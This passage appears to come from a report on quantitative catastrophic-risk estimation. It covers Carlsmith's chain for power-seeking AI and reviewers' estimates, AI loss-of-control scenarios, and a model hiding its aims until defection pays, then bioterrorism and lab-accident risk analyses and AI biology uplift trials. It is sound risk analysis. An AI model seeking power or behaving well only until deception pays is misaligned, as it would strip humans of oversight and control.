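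Methods from nuclear safety help less here than elsewhere because a trained AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates. In the comments under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a risk modeller agreed with a critic that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case. Jackson and colleagues found that writers on catastrophic AI risk usually describe several scenarios and leave the probabilities implicit.

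### Carlsmith's six steps

An analyst can make the probabilities explicit by writing down a chain of events that ends in harm and multiplying together the probabilities of each event given the ones before it, as in the cybercrime models. The analyst then places the harm in a severity band, such as 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths.

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its six links end in an existential catastrophe by 2070, an event that drastically reduces what humanity could ever achieve. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or political strategy, and that plan using an accurate picture of the world. Such systems might seek power because it helps with almost any goal. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters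 to estimate probabilities for the same links.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
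| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's result of about 5% averages out to roughly 0.1% a year. The first four links in the chain also give a 14% chance of a smaller harm, more than $1 trillion in damage. That damage is the combined total from many systems, so the 14% doesn't translate directly into the chance of a single event that large.

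Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. Using his lowest plausible value for every link gives a result of about 1%, and using his highest gives about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new values for the links. Faster AI progress could explain part of the rise, but even setting the first link to 100% would raise the product only to 7.9%, so he must also have raised a later link or his allowance for other paths to catastrophe.

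The size of the probability estimate matters for policy. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority, which would be harder to argue if the estimate were 0.05%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy also collected reviews from 12 people, most of whom gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. The table shows estimates from six of the reviewers.

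| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion damage | Power lost | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
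| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for three links but reached an overall estimate ten times lower. Thorstad's two smallest probabilities are for links that Carlsmith put at 40% each, and substituting them for Carlsmith's values lowers the product by a factor of 32,000.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, while the engineer expected them to be built but thought people would prevent very costly failures. If both became certain that developers could build these systems, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. Unlike a single overall forecast, separate estimates for each step show which evidence should change each person's mind.

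The superforecasters gave the first three links a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% versus 21%), but they gave the last three a much lower one (0.5% versus 25%). This resembles the split in the 2023 study, where worried participants and sceptics both expected powerful AI but disagreed about what would follow.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six group answers gives 0.2%, yet their overall estimate was 1%. Some of the gap may come from combining people's answers separately for each link, as with Righetti's reviewers. Kokotajlo's probabilities for each link multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Combining answers can't explain this gap, since both figures come from one person. He gave the higher estimate partly because he distrusted long chains.

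### The multiple-stage objection

Kokotajlo and another reviewer, Soares, objected that splitting an event into many steps can make it look too unlikely, a problem Righetti also mentioned to his reviewers. One cause is that people hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%. If the analyst splits each step in two and people again answer 90%, the result falls to 28%, although the events are the same. The choice of steps is also partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but includes a step not among Carlsmith's six, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

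Forecasters may also overlook correlation between the links, as they can with the steps of a cyberattack. Soares, for example, expected governments and companies to respond badly throughout. He reduced the argument to three links with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same harm. Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives his second link requires. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to 35–40% when he included every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI.

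Soares and Lifland also questioned whether the chain should list the steps to catastrophe or the steps to safety. If catastrophe requires five events, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 3%. If safety instead requires five successes with the same chances, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. Which description is right depends on whether things go well by default, and that can't be determined by arithmetic.

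Carlsmith replied that short arguments can hide steps, just as long ones can exaggerate them, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test because he was trying to keep his answers consistent. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

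*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* proposes replacing Carlsmith's chain with a Bayesian network, so that incentives, for instance, can influence both whether developers build a system and whether they deploy it. The network gives a 1.68% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. The 2070 figure is lower than Carlsmith's, although the multiple-stage objection suggests that using a chain makes his estimate too low.

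Much of that difference comes from timing. The network's estimate for 2070 rises to 5.32% if developers build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by then. The increase implies a 32% chance that they do, about half of Carlsmith's 65% for his first link. Changing the structure doesn't lower an estimate by itself, because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact answer if each one is right. But a new structure can prompt people to give different inputs.

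Vivid detail can instead push estimates up. People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, even though each added detail can only make the story less likely. Carlsmith worried that his scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that the people he discussed it with most were heavily selected for concern about AI. Putting a probability on every link partly corrects for this bias, because each detail then lowers the total. But adding links for this reason makes the multiple-stage problem worse.

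### A framework with bands instead of numbers

Carlsmith analysed one path in depth. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace to cover many paths in less detail. Its framework is a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing when the paper described it.

Assessors first go through a list of possible hazards in four categories: the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they imagine that property at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm both from doing a task too well and from failing at it, because a system may plan very well and still misunderstand its instructions.

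The assessors then trace each path forwards from the AI system and backwards from the harm. A forward path might start with advanced reasoning, lead to the discovery of a software flaw, and end in a power grid failure. Working backwards from the grid failure can reveal causes that the assessors missed when working forwards. They then combine their estimates for each step into a likelihood for the whole path.

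They record that likelihood as a band. The eight main bands are each a factor of ten wide, from 1 in 10 or more down to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. A ninth covers events less likely than 1 in a trillion. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. A grid converts each pair of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

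Assessors can also classify severity by financial damage, but this scale does not always match the one for deaths. The starting points of the first three bands equate one death with $10 million. The fourth band starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is $1 million per death. A $100 billion loss therefore falls in the fourth band, even though it equals 10,000 deaths at $10 million each, which would fall in the third.

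For every path, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the workbook keeps the highest remaining estimate. This guards against complacency but pushes estimates upwards. The workbook also reports the highest risk level in each group of hazards instead of a total, which can hide accumulated risk because fifty paths at level 6 produce the same summary as one.

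### What a band gives up

Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls in the 1% to 10% band. Combined with the highest severity band, it produces risk level 9, the maximum. The ends of his range, 1% and 40%, also produce level 9. His uncertainty therefore does not affect the level, but a policy that cut the risk from 40% to 1% would not lower it either.

Lower levels are also broad. Level 5 includes paths with expected deaths ranging from less than one to nearly 5,000. Regulators cannot add bands together precisely either. Twenty separate hazards, each with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, have a combined probability between about 0.2% and 2%, so a regulator cannot tell whether they exceed a 1% limit.

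Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands to avoid false precision about events that have never happened. A number with a wide credible interval would express the same uncertainty, and an analyst could still add it to other estimates or compare it with a limit. But bands are easier to agree on and may be good enough for deciding which paths to study first.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, covers six risks and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate ones. For each risk, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them to show where someone could intervene. The study gives no probabilities, so a regulator couldn't compare its results with a risk threshold, but separating the two kinds of loss of control is useful for estimation. A sudden loss may involve an identifiable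 event that forecasters can date, while a gradual loss may not, and a one-way chain of steps poorly describes changes that reinforce one another.

### What observed misbehaviour can change

Carlsmith and his reviewers made their estimates between 2021 and 2023, so the estimates do not reflect how AI models behaved in 2025 and 2026. Misbehaviour in those models is most relevant to his third link, the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. Suppose testers observe a kind of misbehaviour that had an 80% chance of appearing if the third link is true and a 40% chance if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the third link rises from 40% to 57%, and the product of all the links' probabilities rises from 5.1% to 7.3%.

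The same observation may lower the probability of a later link. Carlsmith expected early failures to act as warnings that prompt recalls, new laws and safer designs. If the warning reduced the probability of the fifth link, humanity's permanent loss of power, from 40% to 28%, it would cancel the whole increase. Forecasters who agree about what a model did can therefore disagree about whether the total risk went up. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a system with long-term aims may have reason to behave well until it has more to gain by acting differently.

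In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, an assessor judges how closely a test resembles real use and can then enter the result as partial evidence for one step. But tests of misbehaviour mostly measure the probability of a failure, and the rate they find is weak evidence of severity. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates the expected loss from each use from that probability, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the average severity of that harm.

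Suppose people give an AI model a billion tasks a year and it misbehaves in 1% of them. If 1 in 10,000 of those failures causes harm, at an average cost of $50,000, there are 1,000 harmful incidents and an expected loss of $50 million a year. If one of those incidents costs $1 billion instead, the loss rises to about $1.05 billion. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 1% in both cases, so to estimate the larger loss, an analyst would also need to know what the system can access and how quickly people could stop it.

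## Earlier risk assessments of bioterrorism and laboratory accidents

Analysts estimated the risk of rare biological catastrophes long before today's AI models existed. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, and a National Academies committee later found serious faults in it. In 2014 and 2015, scientists estimated how often laboratory work on modified influenza viruses would accidentally start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

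### An event tree for bioterrorism

A presidential directive required DHS to assess the risk of bioterrorism every two years, as a basis for deciding which threats to prepare for. Its analysts used an event tree, a method from nuclear safety. The tree starts with an attack and branches at each later stage, such as the attackers' choice of biological agent and how they release it. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches. Analysts can use the probability and death toll of each path to calculate expected deaths.

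DHS asked the National Academies to review the work. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also criticised the use of an event tree that assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choice of agent, because terrorists can look at a country's defences before they choose.

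Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack each year, and experts think attackers would choose agent A 80% of the time and agent B 20%. An attack would kill an average of 10,000 people with A or 6,000 with B. Expected deaths are then 0.01 × (0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 6,000), or 92 a year. If a new vaccine cuts the average deaths from an attack with A to 1,000 and the 80/20 split stays the same, expected deaths fall to 20 a year. But if attackers learn of the vaccine and all switch to B, expected deaths fall only to 60. An analyst who assumed a fixed split would credit the vaccine with saving 72 lives a year instead of 32.

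The committee also thought the probability models were needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support. A tree with ten stages and four branches at each stage has more than a million paths, and no expert knows enough about bioterrorism to tell most of them apart. So much detail also makes it harder for outsiders to find a model's mistakes or work out which assumptions matter. The committee unanimously concluded that DHS needed a better assessment, with more attention to how officials could reduce the risk.

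The National Research Council collected several alternatives from outside experts. A common idea was to model the attackers' decisions directly, as Parnell, Smith and Moxley did in a paper listed in GIT Security's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*. In these models, the government chooses its defences first, and the attackers then choose their best option. In the example, attackers who want to kill as many people as possible would choose A before the vaccine and B after it, so expected deaths would fall from 100 to 60 a year. This avoids the error of assuming fixed odds, but the analyst has to assume that attackers know how deadly each agent is and care mainly about the death toll, when real attackers may simply use whatever they can get.

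### Whether attackers' choices can have probabilities

Supporters of DHS's approach answered the critics. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, pointed out that governments and businesses had used such methods for more than 30 years in fields such as industrial safety and medicine, though they acknowledged that applying them to terrorism was new and controversial. In a 2010 paper with three colleagues, they argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They wrote that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether the risk comes from terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems.

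Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disagreed, because attackers can research their options before choosing one and may know more about some of them than the analyst does. Suppose analysts know of ten methods of attack and give each a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. If attackers picked a method at random, 10% of attacks would succeed. But attackers who can test all ten methods first have a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. If they attack only when they have found one, nearly every attack will succeed. The analysts' 10% is a reasonable summary of what they know about each method, but it badly underestimates the success rate of actual attacks.

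The two positions are easier to reconcile for a forecast than for a decision. An analyst can account for everything attackers might know and still make a fair estimate of this year's risk. But the analyst can't use that estimate to work out how much a new vaccine would reduce the risk, because its probabilities apply to attackers who face the old defences. The analyst would have to ask the experts again for each defence being considered. Brown and Cox recommended robust decision analysis, which is a way to find defences that work acceptably well under many different assumptions about the attackers. Righetti's doubling of intent in the AI case accounts for one kind of reaction by attackers.

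The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) received the committee's draft in January 2008 and wrote a technical review of it. After the final report came out that September, DHS promised to use all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its later assessments, which left DHS to decide which recommendations qualified.

### Two estimates from the same accident reports

The risk of laboratory accidents seems easier to estimate than that of bioterrorism, since nobody plans accidents to get past defences. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports an argument by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby that past accidents at least allow an estimate based on evidence. The disputed experiments had made avian influenza viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Supporters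 hoped the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous natural strains. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such research. It multiplied the rate of laboratory infections by the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. The infection rate came from US reports of accidents involving dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, workers caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The chance of a global outbreak, 5–60%, came from models of influenza.

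They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected, and they reported a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, since their inputs give about 17 million. Their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year fits the corrected figure.

Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, used the same accident reports. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he calculated that an infection would spread beyond a worker in his laboratory less than once every 33 billion years. The table breaks down the gap between the two estimates into factors that multiply to about 40 million.

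| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out infections with bacteria | 4 | No evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Counts his 10 staff instead of the average of 34 people per laboratory | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time there |
| Better containment, training and work in pairs | 10 | "Arbitrary" |
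| Vaccinates staff | 2.9 | Accident rates already reflect vaccination for many pathogens |
| Gives antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The same holds for prompt treatment |
| Vaccine and drugs make an infected worker less contagious | 100 | 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantines exposed staff | 100 | Works only if someone notices the exposure |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic strains | 2 | Contradicts the reason for doing the experiments |

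### The inputs that produced the gap

Together, the two factors of 100 contribute a factor of 10,000 to the 40 million. Fouchier assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed a hundredth as much virus, and that quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one at most. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby used clinical data to estimate that drug treatment reduces a patient's contagiousness about fivefold, and a well-matched vaccine perhaps 1.7-fold.

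Their objection to the quarantine factor is more damaging, because it applies to several rows of the table. If nobody notices an exposure, the worker gets no drugs and no quarantine. Fouchier's lowest value for the chance that an infection spreads is 0.00025%. But if 1 infection in 100 goes unnoticed and has a 2.5% chance of spreading, the overall chance is 0.025% even if the other 99 never spread, a hundred times Fouchier's figure. The 2.5% is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest value, halved to allow for a less transmissible virus. Analysts of cyberattacks make the same kind of error when they multiply the probabilities of an attack's steps as if the steps were independent.

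The factor of 10 for better containment was also a guess, as Fouchier acknowledged, although he considered it conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had begun when staff sent out material they wrongly thought was harmless or uncontaminated. Airtight cabinets in the laboratory that sends such material do not protect workers in the laboratory that receives it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) later attributed 86 of 128 incidents reported to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to human error.

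Other disagreements mattered less. Fouchier took the absence of viral infections in 70,000 person-years as evidence of a rate below 1 in 70,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby correctly pointed out that the upper limit under the rule of three is 3 in 70,000, but this only triples the estimate.

The accident reports are not enough to determine how easily an infection would spread. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, they include 11 infections across all containment levels, none of which caused a death or infected anyone else. But none of the 11 involved a virus, so they are weak evidence about influenza.

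Fouchier's figure also does not account for the possibility that his reasoning is wrong. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is correct, the reader's mean estimate is at least 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year. This is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure, so nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the possibility that he is wrong.

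Fouchier also noted that he knew of no recorded infections in a decade of transmission studies, and that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. He thought Lipsitch and Inglesby had greatly overestimated the death toll, because mild cases of avian influenza often go unrecorded and a virus adapted to ferrets may be less dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the ferret argument also weakened the case for the research, because if spread between ferrets is a poor guide to spread between people, the experiments are less useful for identifying dangerous natural strains.

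### Klotz's calculations

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted, for the sake of argument, Fouchier's infection rate of 1 in a million per laboratory-year and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years. This gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. If an infection has a 10% chance of starting a pandemic, and the pandemic would kill 140 million people, expected deaths are 4,200, or 14 per laboratory-year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study with 14 expected deaths a year.

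Klotz accepted only half of Fouchier's calculation, however, and replaced his estimate of the chance of spread, which was at most 0.003%. With Fouchier's estimate, the 14 deaths per laboratory-year become 0.004. In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (Fouchier, 2015), Fouchier complained that Klotz had given no reason for the replacement and objected that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, not 30. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories as of 2017. The number of laboratories affects the total risk but not the deaths per laboratory-year.

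In the same reply, Fouchier conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that containment could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. Both sides had written out every step, so he could say exactly which inputs he would reconsider.

### The Gryphon assessment

During the funding pause, NIH commissioned an independent assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for $1.1 million (CIDRAP, *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*). Gryphon used fault trees to model how accidents infect workers, then simulated local outbreaks and global spread (Casagrande 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of errors and breakdowns that could cause it.

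NIH had asked Gryphon for the absolute risk of an accident. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explains that Gryphon could provide only relative risks because data were missing. Human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet Gryphon found only one source that had measured human error directly in biological laboratories, a study of animal bites to veterinary technicians. Gryphon took most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

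Gryphon could still compare viruses, because a worker is as likely to overfill a tube of one virus as of another. It estimated that work with the SARS virus was 0.03 times as likely to infect someone as work with seasonal influenza, which laboratories handle at a lower level of containment. The 90% range was narrow, from 0.02 to 0.04, because an error that affects both risks equally barely changes their ratio, as in Righetti's comparison of the risks with and without AI.

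The comparison also showed which experiments carried the most risk. Gryphon concluded that an influenza virus as transmissible as a pandemic strain, with a fatality rate of at least 5%, would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits posed less risk than the 1918 strain. Officials could use this ranking to decide which experiments needed the closest oversight without knowing how often laboratories have accidents.

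Gryphon's draft did include a rough absolute figure. Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal influenza. It estimated that if three infections had gone unreported, these laboratories would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, called the three infections an educated guess. For a record with no infections, the rule of three also gives three in 2,000 laboratory-years as the upper confidence limit on the infection rate.

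Klotz adapted the draft's numbers to transmissible avian influenza by assuming SARS-level precautions. The table compares the result with the earlier estimates, all per laboratory-year.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Klotz, from Gryphon's draft | Klotz, from Fouchier's infection rate | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker infected | 1 in 500 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.4% | 10% | 0.00025–0.003% |
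| Both happen | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million to 1.4 billion | 90 million | 140 million | Not estimated |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.4 million | 16 | 14 | Not estimated |

Klotz's two totals, 16 and 14 deaths, are close only by coincidence. The infection rate he took from Gryphon's draft is 45 times higher than Fouchier's, but Gryphon's chance of spread is 25 times lower than the 10% Klotz used before. Klotz thought Gryphon's value for spread was probably about 50 times too low, because Gryphon treated a local outbreak as a separate step required before a pandemic.

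Later analysts still needed absolute numbers. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* interprets Gryphon's work as implying a 0.002–0.1% yearly chance that an accident in US research of this type causes a pandemic. It doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016–0.8%. The range still spans a factor of 50 because both ends were multiplied by eight, so it doesn't include any uncertainty about the two added assumptions.

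Ritterson and Casagrande found that relative risks could not settle the policy debate, because without absolute numbers people kept arguing about how much risk was acceptable. They proposed a national system for reporting laboratory accidents and near misses, modelled on the one that US aviation regulators set up after a 1974 airliner crash near Washington killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Ritterson and Casagrande estimated that $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of the main US infectious disease institute, would pay for significant progress on the missing data.

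## Testing estimates of events that have never happened

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and another puts it at 1.5%. The simplest test is to wait and see which figure fits the record better. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the record under one estimate divided by its probability under the other. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 0.997 under the lower estimate and 0.985 under the higher one. After n such years, the ratio in favour of the lower estimate is

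(0.997 / 0.985)^n

Ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.13 to 1, raising an undecided observer's credence in it from 50% to 53%. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 after 247 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from 133 years without one. Smaller risks take even longer to tell apart. Favouring an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 over one of 0.3% by 20 to 1 would take about 1,000 years without an epidemic.

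The risk will not stay constant for 250 years, so analysts look for parts of an estimate that they can check sooner.

### A laboratory trial of one step

Righetti's model of engineered epidemics includes the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial of how much AI improves this kind of skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

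Participants worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Based on the counts, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. Righetti's AI case assumed a gain of 10 points in a three-month trial, so mid-2025 models had probably not reached that level. But the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, Active Site would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

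Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

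The trial also left out some of the work an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of working on one project from start to finish.

### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
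|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists know the laboratory work best, but their estimates were furthest from the result, perhaps because experts forget how hard familiar work is for beginners. There were only 17 virologists, so chance may explain part of the difference.

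Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small revision is reasonable. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and a trial of 2025 models is limited evidence about 2028 models. The estimate also covered accidental releases by trained scientists, which have little to do with what novices can learn from AI.

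The forecasters also considered a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if only 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. The forecasters expected a success rate with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their answers were much closer together in the second survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then.

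### Newer models and other trials

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way, according to METR (2026), which recommends running such trials about twice a year. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost. It also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do for people who have had more time to learn to use it. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine.

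A later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. In the DNA task, 56 people with AI appeared to have requested the right materials, but only 12 (21%) succeeded, which pointed to a lack of manual skill. The analysis found that just 29 of the 56 had used the right pieces of DNA and the right method, so the success rate at the manual stage was up to 41% (12 of 29).

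The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so better advice might not have brought everyone to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore show a larger effect.

The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. An analyst would need the success rate of similar novices without AI to calculate uplift from this finding.

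Some developers run much smaller trials. In November 2026 Reflection, which develops the AI model Beam, gave 20 people five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used another AI model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But one of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the true share of Beam users who would do so could be as high as 39%. The trial also had no group that used only the internet, so it could not measure how much either model added.

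Even large studies can end up with small groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study whose organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams. They divided the teams into 12 groups, three each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The groups averaged 44 teams, fewer than the number of people in each group of the Active Site trial.

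### Track records on ordinary questions

When analysts can't check a forecast, they can check the forecaster's other predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 existential risk tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

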